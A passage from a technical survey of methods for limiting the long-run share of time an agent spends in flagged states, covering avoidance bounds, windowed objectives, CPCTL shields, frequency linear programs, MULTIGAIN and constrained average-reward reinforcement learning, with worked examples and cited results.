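Omidi, Petrik and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs*, use this fact to compute the probability of avoiding unsafe states. They take a model with known probabilities, make the system stay forever in any unsafe state it enters, and give a reward of 1 for each safe step. They prove that the highest achievable long-run average reward from a state equals the highest achievable probability of staying safe forever. Standard linear programming for average rewards then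 solves the avoidance problem without a discount factor. Earlier methods used one to give later steps less weight so that the computation would converge.

Tests of the method used two simulated systems with random disturbances: an object that has to keep its position and speed within bounds, and a pendulum balanced upright. Each model had a grid of states (161 by 161 for the object and 201 by 201 for the pendulum) and 81 actions. The computed safe set agreed with the known undiscounted solution, while the boundary from the discounted method shifted with the discount rate. Lowering the required probability of staying safe from 1 towards 0.4 nearly doubled the set of acceptable starting states for the pendulum but hardly enlarged it for the moving object.

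These probabilities hold for the grid model, whose transitions Omidi and colleagues estimated from 100 simulations for each state and action. An outcome with a probability of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 100 simulations, so a state computed to be certainly safe may carry a small risk.

Making flagged states inescapable also changes what the limit restricts. For agents A and B, it means setting b to 0, which raises the share of time in flagged states from 1% to 100% for both. 100% is the correct probability of ever being flagged, but it doesn't show how quickly either agent recovers.

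### Limits over windows

A designer who wants to prevent long blocks of flagged states can instead measure the share of time spent in them within a window of fixed length. Klaška, Kučera and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Local Satisfaction of Long-Run Average Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a device that should fail at most once a month on average. The device can meet this average and still have a 20% chance of failing twice in two weeks, in which case its users will probably consider it unreliable.

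The main example is a machine that should run 90% of the time and spend the other 10% on maintenance, ideally with exactly one maintenance step in every ten. All the policies compared achieve this 90/10 split in the long run.

- The best memoryless policy returns to running after each maintenance step and begins maintenance with probability 1/9 at each running step. A randomly placed window of ten steps has exactly one maintenance step with probability 0.43. If the machine tends to stay in maintenance for longer, this probability falls towards 0.
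- A policy with a small memory, which counts some of the running steps and randomises the rest, achieves 0.74.
- A policy that counts nine running steps and then performs maintenance achieves 1.

Klaška and colleagues score a policy by the expected "badness" of a randomly placed window. The designer chooses how to measure badness, for example as the distance between the window's shares and the target, or as 1 if the window breaks a limit and 0 if it doesn't. These two measures can rank agents in opposite orders. In windows of 1,000 steps, agent A's flagged share differs from 1% by about 1 percentage point on average, and agent B's by about 2, so A scores better on distance. But A exceeds 1% in about 34% of windows and B in about 2%, because B's flagged steps all fall in a few windows, so B scores better on the second measure. To rule out long blocks, the designer has to penalise the size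 of an excess as well as its occurrence.

Finding the best policy for windows is NP-hard even if the environment has no randomness. Suppose each window has as many steps as a network has states, and each state should have an equal share of every window. The agent then has to visit every state once before it repeats any, and deciding whether such a tour exists is NP-complete.

The LocalSynt algorithm therefore searches by gradient descent, adjusting the policy's probabilities in small steps to lower a combined penalty with three parts: the error in the long-run shares, the irregularity of the gaps between visits to states with the same label, and the amount of randomness in the policy. The weights on these parts must be chosen carefully. In one test with a target of 80% running and 20% maintenance, too much weight on regularity produced a policy that alternated between the two.

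In a larger test, the agent moved around a ring of states with different target shares. For six states and windows of up to 21 steps, LocalSynt reached an average distance of 0.080 from the target, compared with 0.140 and 0.175 for two hand-designed policies. For three states, one of the hand-designed policies did better than LocalSynt. Most of LocalSynt's best policies missed the long-run target slightly but did better over the windows. LocalSynt took about 0.2 seconds per search step for 20 states, while evaluating a policy exactly timed out after 15 minutes with only eight states.

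LocalSynt makes bad windows less likely or less bad on average, but it doesn't guarantee a maximum for any window. All these tests used environments without randomness, where the agent controls every move. A designer should expect worse windows than these if chance can move the agent into a flagged state.

### CPCTL and the SC2 shield

Some PCTL requirements can constrain the agent at every step, including during training. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* introduces Continuing PCTL (CPCTL), a subset of PCTL designed for this purpose. Its formulas can use labels, negated labels, "and", and lower bounds on the probability that one condition holds either forever or until a second one holds as well. CPCTL has no "or" and no operator for "at the next step". Results by Katoen and colleagues imply that every CPCTL formula is a safety property.

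CPCTL goes beyond a list of avoidance bounds because one probability bound can contain another. An example is

P≥0.9 ( G P≥0.6 ( G ¬flagged ) ),

where G stands for "always". From the inside out, the formula first picks out the states from which the agent has at least a 60% chance of never being flagged. It then requires a probability of at least 90% that the agent stays among these states forever. One could read the other states as those in which a person should take over.

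A policy that minimises the chance of being flagged may do badly on a nested formula. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* gives an example where both thresholds are 7/12. The policy most likely to avoid the flag does so with probability 3/4, but it stays among the acceptable states with probability only 1/2, so it fails. Another policy stays among them with probability 2/3 and passes. In a test with a robot on slippery ground, the best policy for a nested formula took a corridor with a higher overall risk of reaching an unsafe edge, but a lower risk of entering states where that danger was high.

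A shield restricts an agent's choices so that the agent cannot violate a requirement. In *SC2*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli build a shield for CPCTL that works in three stages.

1. From a known model, compute for each state which probabilities some policy can guarantee for the parts of the formula.
2. Attach to the agent's current state the probabilities that it still has to guarantee. At each step, the agent chooses a distribution over actions and new guarantees for every possible next state. The shield admits the choice only if the new guarantees are achievable and their average is at least as high as the current one.
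3. Train a neural network by ordinary reinforcement learning on the restricted choices. If the network proposes something inadmissible, mix the proposal with a choice known to be safe until the result is admissible.

Suppose an agent has to guarantee a 99% chance of never being flagged. A fast action leads with equal probability to a state where the best possible guarantee is 100% or to one where it is 95%, for an average of 97.5%. A slow action keeps the guarantee at 100%. If the agent had to pick a single action, it could choose only the slow one. SC2 lets it choose the fast action with a probability of up to 0.4, because 0.4 · 0.975 + 0.6 · 1 = 0.99. If the agent then lands in the worse state, it has to guarantee only 95% from there.

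Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the agent satisfies the formula throughout training, and that an optimal policy in the restricted problem earns as much reward as any policy that satisfies the formula. They trained agents in four simulated environments: a media-streaming buffer, a grid with bombs, and two versions of Pacman, the larger with more than 100,000 states. The nested formula had an inner threshold of 0.6 and an outer one of 0.5 or 0.9. They measured reward in the experiments, since safety followed from the proof. The proof requires correct transition probabilities before training begins, so the method works only in environments whose dangers someone has already modelled. The safety model for Pacman could ignore the coins, though, because they affect only the reward.

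### Why a shield needs a budget

A shield cannot enforce a long-run limit in the same way. It blocks choices that would make the requirement impossible to meet. But if an agent can meet a 1% limit from every state, then after any history it can still meet the limit by behaving well from then on. No choice makes the limit impossible to meet, so the shield never blocks anything, even if the agent keeps postponing its good behaviour and spends all its time in flagged states.

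A shield therefore needs a stronger rule that can fail in finite time, such as a budget. One example is

F(n) ≤ 0.01 · n + 10 for every n.

Dividing the budget by n gives a flagged share of at most 1% plus 10/n after n steps, so any run that keeps to the budget also meets the long-run limit. Such a run has at most 10,010 flagged steps in a million. The shield can track the count and restrict the agent when little of the budget remains.

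The budget excludes many runs that the long-run limit permits, including all those with an early block of more than 10 flagged steps. It also works only if the agent can stay unflagged when the shield requires it. If leaving a flagged state takes time, as it does for agent B, the shield must keep enough in reserve for a whole block before it permits an action that could lead to a flagged state. If the environment can flag the agent at any moment, no shield can guarantee the budget on every run. Over a million steps, agent A's count typically differs from its mean by about 430, far more than a reserve of 10. In that case, the designer has to aim for a lower average, hold a larger reserve and accept a small probability of exceeding the budget.

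For an episode of fixed length, such a budget becomes an avoidance bound once the state includes the count. In the media-streaming test of SC2, for example, the agent fills a buffer at a fast or a slow rate, and a counter records how often it has chosen the fast rate. A state is unsafe if the count exceeds half the length of the episode. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also mention shields for limits on expected discounted costs. A discounted total gives the most weight to early steps and very little to distant ones, whereas a long-run average depends on the distant ones.

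### When to use which

For tasks that never end, a long-run average is useful because it doesn't depend on a horizon. If an agent has a 1% chance of being flagged in each million steps, it has about a 9.6% chance over ten million, and a flag is almost certain eventually. An avoidance bound therefore needs a cut-off time, which may have nothing to do with the task. The bound also doesn't restrict what the agent does after the first flagged step, whereas recovering from a fault lowers the long-run average time spent in flagged states.

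A long-run average is a poor measure of harm that outlasts the step that caused it. Deleting the only copy of a dataset may take one step in a million, a share of 0.0001%. Later good behaviour lowers this share but doesn't bring the data back. An avoidance bound is the better requirement here, but a limit of 0.00000001 on the entry probability per step may force the agent to give up most of its useful work, or may be impossible for any available policy to meet.

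Sometimes the designer can avoid the choice by flagging the result instead of the act. Suppose the designer flags every state in which the dataset is missing. If nothing can restore the data, the agent can never leave these states, so a 1% limit on the expected long-run share of time spent in them is a 1% limit on the probability of ever losing the dataset. If a backup restores the data within a day, the same limit caps the average share of time that users are without it.

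## Computing a policy when the model is fully known

When a designer knows every transition probability of an MDP, a computer can find the policy that earns the most reward within a limit on flagged time. The share of time a policy spends in flagged states depends on its action probabilities through fractions such as a / (a + b), which are awkward to optimise. The standard method solves for the shares of time first, then works out the policy from them.

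### The frequency linear program

Write x(s, a) for the long-run fraction of steps at which the agent is in state s and takes action a, r(s, a) for the reward it earns there, and P(t | s, a) for the probability that it then moves to state t. The average reward per step is

Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a), with the sum over all states and actions.

The task is to make this as large as possible under four conditions:

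1. For every state t, the agent is in t as often as it arrives there: Σ x(t, a), summed over actions, equals Σ x(s, a) · P(t | s, a), summed over all states and actions.
2. All the x(s, a) add up to 1.
3. The x(s, a) of the flagged states add up to at most 0.01.
4. No x(s, a) is negative.

Every expression is a weighted sum of the unknowns, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve with many thousands of unknowns. Condition 1, known as flow conservation, is the balance equation for Markov chains with the agent's choices left open. It also holds for policies with memory, because on any run the number of times the agent has entered a state differs by at most one from the number of times it has left. A policy with memory whose shares settle therefore can't earn more than the program's optimum.

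The policy chooses action a in state s with a probability equal to x(s, a) divided by the total share of s. Brázdil and colleagues prove that, inside each recurrent class, an agent following this policy takes each action with the relative frequency that the solution assigns to it. If a state has a share of 0, the division is undefined, and the agent needs an action there that leads towards the states it is meant to occupy.

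### A worked example

An agent has a normal state and a flagged state. In the normal state, the action "fast" gives a reward of 2 and leads to the flagged state with probability 0.02, while "careful" gives a reward of 1 and never leads there. In the flagged state, the agent receives no reward and leaves with probability 0.5 at each step.

Write f, c and d for the shares of fast, careful and flagged steps. The agent enters the flagged state as often as it leaves it, so

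0.02 · f = 0.5 · d, or d = 0.04 · f.

The three shares add up to 1, so c = 1 − 1.04 · f, and the average reward is

2 · f + c = 1 + 0.96 · f.

More fast steps always mean more reward. Without a limit, the best policy has no careful steps, which gives f = 1/1.04, a flagged share of 3.8% and an average reward of 1.92. With a 1% limit on d, f can be at most 0.25. The best policy then has 25% fast steps, 74% careful and 1% flagged, with an average reward of 1.24. Since the agent spends 99% of its time in the normal state, it should choose "fast" there with probability 0.25/0.99, or about 25%.

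| Probability of "fast" in the normal state | Flagged share | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 25/99 | 1.0% | 1.24 |
| 1/2 | 2.0% | 1.47 |
| 1 | 3.8% | 1.92 |

The optimal policy spends as much time in flagged states as the limit allows. If d is the flagged share of time, the average reward is 1 + 24 · d, so each extra percentage point of flagged time adds 0.24 to the average reward until the share reaches 3.8%. Linear programming software reports this rate along with the solution, and a designer can use it to judge how much reward a stricter limit would sacrifice. Whenever more flagged time increases the reward, as it does here, the limit also predicts how much flagged time the agent will have.

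Always choosing "careful" earns only 1, and always choosing "fast" breaks the limit, so the agent has to mix the two to earn more within the limit. It can do this at random or by counting. A policy that chooses "fast" at exactly 25 of every 99 normal steps also earns 1.24 with a 1% flagged share. If the chain has one recurrent class and there is a single share limit, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state. This is because a linear program with an optimum has an optimal solution with no more nonzero unknowns than independent constraints. For n states, flow conservation and normalisation give n independent constraints and the share limit adds one, so at most one state needs two actions.

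### Leaving a margin

A policy that meets the long-run limit exactly can still exceed it in a finite deployment. Over 10,000 steps, the optimal policy above averages about 100 flagged steps, with a standard deviation of about 17, so nearly half of such deployments end with a flagged share above 1%. If at most about one deployment in twenty should exceed 100 flagged steps, the designer has to lower the limit in the program to roughly 0.75%, which reduces the average reward from 1.24 to 1.18.

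Errors in the model have a similar effect. Suppose "fast" really leads to the flagged state with probability 0.03 instead of 0.02. The policy computed for 0.02 then has a flagged share of about 1.5%, and the software gives no warning because the solution is correct for the model it received. A designer who is unsure of the probability can compute the policy for 0.03. If the true value turns out to be 0.02, the average reward will be about 0.08 lower than with the policy computed for 0.02.

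### Adding a limit on block length

Like any limit on the share alone, the program does not distinguish agent A's short flagged episodes from agent B's long ones. But a designer can add a limit on episode length without leaving linear programming. The frequency with which an agent enters the flagged states is

e = Σ x(s, a) · P(flagged | s, a), with the sum over unflagged states s and all actions,

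and the mean length of a flagged episode is the flagged share divided by e. To limit the mean length to 20 steps, one requires the flagged share to be at most 20 · e, which is again a comparison of weighted sums. Agent A enters the flagged state at 0.099% of all steps, so its allowance under this condition is 1.98%, and it passes. Agent B's allowance is 0.0198%, and it fails. The same device can limit misbehaviour as a fraction of requests: the share of steps at which the agent mishandles a request must be at most 1% of the share of steps at which it handles one.

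Policies that produce the same steady-state distribution can have very different mixing times, which measure how long they take to approach it. *Fast Mixing Steady-State Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) is about finding the memoryless policy that converges fastest to a given target distribution. It assumes the MDP is ergodic, meaning that the share of time an agent spends in each state over the long run doesn't depend on where it starts.

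### Why several recurrent classes break the program

The conditions above do not include the starting state. This causes no error if every policy leads to a single recurrent class, but otherwise the program can divide the agent's time among recurrent classes in a way that is impossible from that state. For example, the agent in the section on logics goes from a setup state to a careful or a careless routine, and its expected flagged share is 1.9%. Flow conservation holds inside each routine however the total of 1 is divided between them, so the program can assign all the time to the careful routine and return a flagged share of 1%, which no policy can achieve from the setup state.

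Early work on steady-state policies avoided the difficulty by restricting the model. In *The steady-state control problem for Markov decision processes*, Akshay, Bertrand and colleagues (2013) asked whether some policy gives an ergodic MDP exactly a stated distribution over states. In the example with "fast" and "careful", such a policy exists for 99% normal and 1% flagged, but not for 95% and 5%, because the flagged share cannot exceed 3.8%. Akshay and colleagues showed that if any policy achieves the distribution, even one that randomises and uses its whole history, a memoryless randomised policy does too.

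A designer usually needs only bounds on the share of time spent in some states, and real models often have states that an agent can never return to. In *Steady-State Policy Synthesis for Verifiable Control* (2019), Velasquez handled this case by searching for policies that make the resulting chain recurrent, even if the MDP also allows policies that don't. The linear program solves the problem in polynomial time, whereas the earlier bound for exact distributions was PSPACE, a class whose hardest problems may take exponential time with the best known algorithms. Velasquez ran the method on MDPs with more than 10,000 states. Velasquez also proved that the problem becomes NP-hard if the policy must always take the same action in the same state. The frequency of each action must then satisfy a yes-or-no condition, which linear programming cannot express.

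### Tracking where the agent settles

To handle several recurrent classes in full, the linear program has to account for how the agent reaches each class as well as what it does there. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (2020) gives a program for this general case. Brázdil and colleagues had earlier given one for several average rewards at once. Theirs relies on end components, which are sets of states and actions within which the agent can remain forever and can get from any state to any other. A maximal end component is one that no larger end component contains.

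The agent works in two modes. In travelling mode, it moves towards the end components. At some point it settles, and from then on it follows a policy that keeps it in the component it has reached. Besides x(s, a) for the settled mode, the program has unknowns y(s, a) for the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s while travelling, and z(s) for the probability that it settles in s. It needs these further conditions:

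1. For every state s, the expected number of arrivals while travelling, plus 1 if s is the starting state, equals Σ y(s, a) + z(s).
2. The z(s) add up to 1.
3. For every maximal end component, the total of z(s) inside it equals the total of x(s, a) inside it.

In the example with a setup state, the agent starts in setup and stays there with probability 0.5 at each step, so the expected number of steps in setup, y, satisfies y = 1 + 0.5 · y, which gives y = 2. At each of these steps, the agent moves to the careful routine with probability 0.45 and to the careless one with probability 0.05, so it enters them with probabilities 2 · 0.45 = 0.9 and 2 · 0.05 = 0.1. Condition 3 forces the routines' time shares to equal these probabilities, which gives the correct flagged share of 1.9%.

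The agent has to remember which mode it is in, and Brázdil and colleagues show that this one bit of memory can be essential. In their example, an agent can either repeat one action in its current state or move permanently to a state where it can only repeat another. The goal is for each repeated action to have an average share of one half. A memoryless policy either never moves or moves with some fixed positive probability at each step. In the second case the agent is certain to move eventually, so the first action's average share is either 1 or 0. An agent that tosses a coin at the start and remembers the result achieves one half for each action. This example refutes an earlier claim that memoryless policies always come arbitrarily close to the best averages.

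### Averages that no run achieves

The coin toss achieves one half only as an average over runs, because each run repeats a single action forever. An optimiser can exploit a bound on expected flagged time in the same way. Suppose an agent must choose irreversibly at the start between an honest routine, which earns 1 per step and is never flagged, and a rogue routine, which earns 3 per step and is always flagged. With a 1% limit on the expected share of flagged time, the best policy picks the rogue routine with probability 0.01 and earns 1.02 per step on average. This is agent C from the section on logics, but here it results from correctly optimising the stated requirement rather than from a rare fault.

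*MULTIGAIN 2.0* (Bals, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2024) describes an extension of PRISM that finds policies for MDPs under steady-state limits, LTL formulas and average rewards together. The paper's example is less contrived. An agent moves on a 3×3 grid with two burning cells, a watering can and a home cell. It must not enter a burning cell before it has the watering can, must spend at least 25% of its time at home, and cannot stay in the same cell for two consecutive steps. It earns 1 for each step in a burning cell, where it puts out the fire.

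The best average reward is 0.5. Under the computed policy, the agent fetches the watering can and then settles into one of two separate loops, one through the burning cells and one through the home cell. Because the agent has to move at every step, it can be at home at most half the time, so an average of 25% at home requires half of all runs to take the home loop. In those runs the agent spends 50% of its time at home and never fights a fire again, while in the other half it never returns home. The average across runs meets the 25% requirement, but half of the runs do not meet it individually.

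Both loops lie in the same end component, so the agent could also fight fires for a long stretch, walk home, stay near home for a long stretch and walk back. In every run, it would then spend close to 25% of its time at home and earn a reward just below 0.5. For requirements on single runs, Brázdil and colleagues prove that a memoryless randomised policy can always come as close as desired to the best values, though reaching them exactly may take unlimited memory. The closer the policy comes to these values, the longer the agent stays in each loop before walking to the other. If one loop were flagged, these long stays would produce agent B's long blocks.

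The rogue routine is different because the agent can't come back from it. For such models, MULTIGAIN has a "unichain" query, which confines the agent's permanent behaviour to one end component. The query checks each component in turn and returns the best one the agent can settle in. In the example with the rogue routine, only the honest routine meets the 1% limit, and the average reward is 1.

### Adding LTL goals

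The requirement to fetch the watering can before entering a fire is an LTL formula. To include it, we add a small automaton that tracks the formula's progress during the agent's run. The automaton has three settings for this formula: the agent is still looking for the can, has found it, or has broken the rule. The program then works on pairs of a cell and a setting, so the model consists of three copies of the grid. The agent moves to another copy when it finds the can or enters a fire without it.

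Velasquez and colleagues look for a deterministic policy on such a product that has a single recurrent class and satisfies both the formula and the steady-state limits. Every run under this policy ends up in the same recurrent class, and a person can inspect the policy as a plain list of moves. Finding it requires an integer program, in which some unknowns can only be 0 or 1, and solving one can take exponentially long in the worst case. MULTIGAIN also offers this method as a separate type of query.

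*LTL-Constrained Steady-State Policy Synthesis* (Křetínský, 2021) allows randomisation and several recurrent classes but still uses an ordinary linear program. Its automaton accepts a run if the run visits certain accepting settings infinitely often, and it is nondeterministic only up to some point in the run. An end component of the product is accepting if it contains an accepting setting. Requiring the formula to hold with probability at least 0.75, for example, then means requiring the agent to settle in accepting components with at least that probability. The paper thus reduces the LTL formula, the steady-state limits and the reward to a single problem with several average rewards. The running time is polynomial in the sizes of the MDP and the automaton.

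The linear program works with frequencies, and a state that the agent visits infinitely often can have a frequency of 0. A solution may therefore assign no time to the accepting states even though it depends on the agent visiting them infinitely often.

### The maintenance example

Forejt and Krčál use their network service to show what this does to a policy. While the service waits for queries, it can choose at each step to go on waiting or to perform one step of maintenance, when it answers no queries. The requirement is

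GF maintenance ∧ G^1 (query → X response),

which is the formula from the section on logics with the frequency raised from 0.95 to 1.

No finite-memory policy can meet this. The service and the policy's memory together form a finite Markov chain. If maintenance happens infinitely often, it occurs in a recurrent class of that chain and takes up a positive share of the time. A query arrives during about half of these maintenance steps, so the share of missed queries is also positive. If the policy eventually stops performing maintenance, it handles all later queries but violates the other half of the formula.

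A policy with unlimited memory succeeds by counting its visits to the waiting state and performing maintenance at visits 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. This schedule is impractical because the last gap within the first million visits is more than 260,000 visits long, and every later gap is twice as long as the one before. If the frequency in the formula is 0.95 instead of 1, maintenance once every 1,000 visits is enough, and the policy only needs a counter up to 1,000. MULTIGAIN offers a general version of this compromise. The user states how many steps may pass on average between visits to accepting states, and the program computes the smallest amount by which all the other limits must be relaxed. The resulting policy needs only one bit of memory.

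### Which frequency formulas are solvable for MDPs

The algorithm for Markov chains does not work for MDPs, because in an MDP the probability of φ from a state depends on the agent's later choices. Each position where φ should hold creates an obligation for the future, and new obligations arise while earlier ones are still unresolved. The work described here gives no algorithm for the whole logic, but two parts of it are solvable.

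Forejt and Krčál solve the case in which every frequency bound is 1 and negation applies only to labels. They add a record of all open obligations to the MDP. There may be arbitrarily many obligations, but those that have reached the same point and require the same event can share an entry, so the record has finitely many possible values. The policy alternates between a phase in which it lets obligations accumulate and a phase in which it works until all of them are fulfilled. It makes the accumulation phases longer and longer so that their frequency is 1. In the service, the first phase consists of waiting for queries and the second includes maintenance.

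Most of the proof shows that policies of this simple form are enough. Other policies can also satisfy a formula. For example, if the service could decline queries, it could decline the i-th one with probability 1/2^i. The expected total number of declined queries is then at most 1, so their frequency is 0 and the formula still holds, even though each query has some chance of being declined. Forejt and Krčál prove that a policy that fits the two-phase scheme can replace any such policy.

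A limit of 1% on flagged time needs a frequency bound of 0.99. Forejt, Krčál and Křetínský (2015), in *Controller synthesis for MDPs and Frequency LTL\GU*, allow any bound, provided that "until" does not appear inside "always" or a frequency operator. The formula G^0.99 ¬flagged qualifies. So does their example of a server that learns its role from a message at startup, because the formula uses "until" only to describe the startup phase. If the server becomes a load balancer, then at 99% of all steps any request must be forwarded at the next step and eventually confirmed. If it becomes a worker, then at 85% of all steps any request must be processed within two steps. The whole formula must hold with probability at least 0.95.

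Their algorithm turns the formula into a deterministic automaton that also keeps track of averages, and combines it with the MDP. Within an end component, the highest probability of satisfying both the conditions on averages and the conditions on infinitely recurring visits is either 0 or 1. Neither kind of condition depends on any finite opening of a run, and the agent can get from every state in the component to every other, so its starting state there makes no difference. The algorithm then marks the components in which the agent can succeed and maximises the probability of reaching one of them.

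To apply a satisfaction bound to the plain formula G^0.99 ¬flagged, the designer solves the linear program for the lowest possible flagged share in each maximal end component and marks the component if that share is at most 1%. In the example with the rogue routine, the designer marks only the honest routine. Requiring probability 1 therefore excludes the rogue routine, but requiring 0.999 still lets a reward-maximising agent enter it in one run out of a thousand.

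Both algorithms take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, like the algorithms for ordinary LTL. Both papers are theoretical and report no running times.

### Model sizes and running times

The best measurements are for MULTIGAIN. Bals and colleagues tested it on square grids, randomly labelling equal numbers of cells a, b, c and d. The agent had to spend between 1% and 50% of its time in cells labelled d and satisfy an LTL formula with probability at least 0.5. In half the tests, it also had to maximise its time in cells labelled c. The times below are in seconds, averaged over 20 grids, on a computer with a laptop processor and 16 GB of memory.

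| Task | 16×16 | 32×32 | 64×64 | 128×128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid b and visit a infinitely often | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 26 |
| The same, with maximal time in c | 0.1 | 0.6 | 10 | 128 |
| Visit a, b and c at least once | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 22 |
| The same, with maximal time in c | 0.3 | 3.2 | 81 | 883 |

On the largest grid, which has 16,384 cells, finding any policy within the limits took less than half a minute, but finding the best one took up to 15 minutes. When Bals and colleagues raised the number of steady-state limits from 10 to 500 on 64×64 grids, the average solving time rose from about 1 second to 2.3 for the easiest formula and from about 6 seconds to 27 for the hardest. A designer can therefore give each kind of flag its own limit and still keep solving times short.

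The choice of solver also affected running time. On the hardest 64×64 task, the commercial program Gurobi took 80 seconds and the free lp_solve took 161, but lp_solve was faster on some easier tasks. Storm, another model checker, handles several average rewards more efficiently than MULTIGAIN by using value iteration, which refines reward estimates step by step without a linear program. When MULTIGAIN 2.0 appeared, Bals and colleagues knew of no other tool that could combine such rewards with LTL formulas and steady-state limits.

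The number of states is the main obstacle. On the hardest task, going from a 64×64 grid to a 128×128 grid quadrupled the number of cells and multiplied the running time by 11. If that rate continued, a 256×256 grid would take more than two and a half hours. Grids also have few states compared with many other problems. An agent whose situation takes 30 yes-or-no facts to describe can have more than a billion states, and the linear program needs an unknown for every action in each state.

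## Agents trained under a limit on average cost

The linear program needs every transition probability, but an agent in reinforcement learning has to do without them. To limit its flagged time, the designer gives every flagged step a cost of 1 and every other step a cost of 0. The long-run average cost of a policy π is

J(π) = lim (N→∞) (1/N) · E[F(N)],

where F(N) is the number of flagged steps among the first N. This is the expected long-run share of flagged steps, so the 1% limit becomes J(π) ≤ 0.01. Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2023), in *ACPO*, define average-cost constraints in this way and allow several at once, each with its own limit.

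### A price on flagged steps

A common way to train under such a constraint is the primal-dual method, which charges the agent a price λ for each flagged step. It alternates between two updates:

1. The agent improves its policy for the priced reward, which is the ordinary reward minus λ at each flagged step.
2. The algorithm estimates the policy's flagged share d and changes the price to max(0, λ + η · (d − 0.01)), where η is a step size.

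The price therefore rises while the agent breaks the limit and falls while the agent is within it.

For example, the agent from the previous section, which has a "fast" and a "careful" action, earns an average reward of 1 + 24 · d, where d can be anything from 0 to 3.8%. With a penalty of λ, the average becomes 1 + (24 − λ) · d. The best policy always chooses "fast" if λ is below 24 and always chooses "careful" if λ is above 24. If λ is exactly 24, all mixtures of the two earn the same average.

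Suppose the price starts at 0, η is 100, and the agent finds the best policy for each price before the price changes. For the first nine rounds, the agent always chooses "fast", with a flagged share of 3.8%, and the price rises by about 2.8 per round. When the price passes 24, the agent switches to "careful". The price then falls by 1 per round until it is below 24 and the agent switches back. In the long run, the agent chooses "fast" in 26% of rounds and "careful" in the rest. Averaged over rounds, the flagged share is 1% and the reward is 1.24, the same as for the best policy, but no round has a flagged share of 1%.

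A real learner changes its policy gradually, which can reduce these swings. But Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, warns that methods based on Lagrange multipliers or penalties often satisfy constraints only weakly or oscillate. If the designer deploys the last policy, the share of time it spends in flagged states depends on when in the oscillation training stopped.

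The designer can instead keep the policies from all rounds, draw one at random at the start of a deployment and follow it forever. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) analyses a method with this kind of output. In the example, the expected flagged share is then 1%, but 26% of deployments have a share of 3.8%. The method meets an expectation bound but can badly fail a satisfaction bound. Switching between the policies every few thousand steps would bring the flagged share in each run close to 1%, provided the agent can always recover from wherever the last policy left it.

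### Why a discounted limit misleads

Most reinforcement learning methods use a discounted total, in which the reward or cost at step k has weight γ^k for some discount factor γ below 1. Multiplying the weights by 1 − γ makes them sum to 1, which turns the discounted cost into a weighted share of flagged steps. With γ = 0.99, the first 500 steps carry 99% of the weight.

For a two-state agent that starts in the normal state and has a long-run flagged share of 1%, the discounted share is

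0.01 · (1 − (1 − γ) / (1 − γ · (1 − a − b))).

| Discounted share | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99, normal start | 0.91% | 0.09% |
| γ = 0.999, normal start | 0.99% | 0.50% |
| γ = 0.9999, normal start | 1.00% | 0.91% |
| γ = 0.99, flagged start | 10.1% | 91.1% |
| Long-run share | 1% | 1% |

With γ = 0.99 and a normal start, agent B seems ten times better than agent A because it rarely reaches the flagged state in the early steps, which carry most of the weight. A training method that limits the discounted share to 1% would also accept an agent with a = 0.00011 and b = 0.00089. This agent's discounted share is 0.99%, but in the long run it spends 11% of its time in the flagged state. If training starts in the flagged state, the method makes the opposite error and rejects agents that meet the long-run limit.

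To bound this error, Wei and colleagues use the fact that the discounted and long-run shares differ by at most (1 − γ) · H, where H is the bias span. The bias span is the largest difference that the starting state makes to a run's total cost, measured relative to the long-run average. Starting flagged instead of normal adds 10 flagged steps in total for agent A and 1,000 for agent B. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 percentage points, γ has to be at least 0.9999 for agent A and 0.999999 for agent B.

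The designer doesn't know H before training, and simply choosing a γ very close to 1 creates other problems. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, point out that discounted methods then converge slowly and can become unstable. Their theoretical guarantees can also disappear, as Agnihotri and colleagues show for constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a widely used method for discounted constraints. The error term subtracted in CPO's guarantee is proportional to 2γ/(1 − γ), which is 198 for γ = 0.99 and 1,998 for γ = 0.999, and grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

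### Learning from a simulator

How much data an agent needs depends on where it can make its mistakes. Wei and colleagues assume a simulator in which the learner can try any action in any state. The learner draws the same number of next states for every pair of state and action, estimates the transition probabilities from them, and runs the primal-dual method on the estimated model. All of its trial and error takes place in the simulator, so the guarantee concerns only the policy that comes out. It comes in two versions, for an MDP with S states and A actions:

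- Relaxed feasibility allows the flagged share to exceed the limit by ε. The number of samples grows in proportion to S · A · (B + H) / ε². B is a bound on the average time that any deterministic memoryless policy takes to reach a recurrent class.
- Strict feasibility allows no excess, and ε limits only the loss of reward. The learner aims for a slightly tighter limit than the real one. The number of samples grows in proportion to S · A · (B + H) / (ε² · ζ²), where ζ is a margin by which some policy is known to beat the limit.

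Both results hold with high probability, leave out constants and logarithmic factors, and rely on a technical condition on the variance of discounted totals. The learner also needs the values of B and H in advance.

A small limit forces the margin ζ to be small, which makes 1/ζ² large. No policy has a flagged share below 0, so with a 1% limit ζ is at most 0.01 and 1/ζ² is at least 10,000. Wei and colleagues construct hard problems in which no learner can avoid this factor. A designer who can tolerate a share of 1.1% could use the relaxed version with ε = 0.001. Even then, the formula gives about ten million samples for each state and action if B + H is 10, and about a billion if it is 1,000. Training an agent that mixes as slowly as agent B therefore takes a lot of computation, even in simulation.

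### Flagged steps during learning

An agent that learns while it works makes its mistakes in the real environment. What matters then is the number of flagged steps above the allowance,

V(T) = F(T) − 0.01 · T,

after T steps of learning. It compares the same count with the same allowance as the budget in the section on what a long-run limit leaves unrestricted, but here the learner has to keep V(T) small without knowing the transition probabilities.

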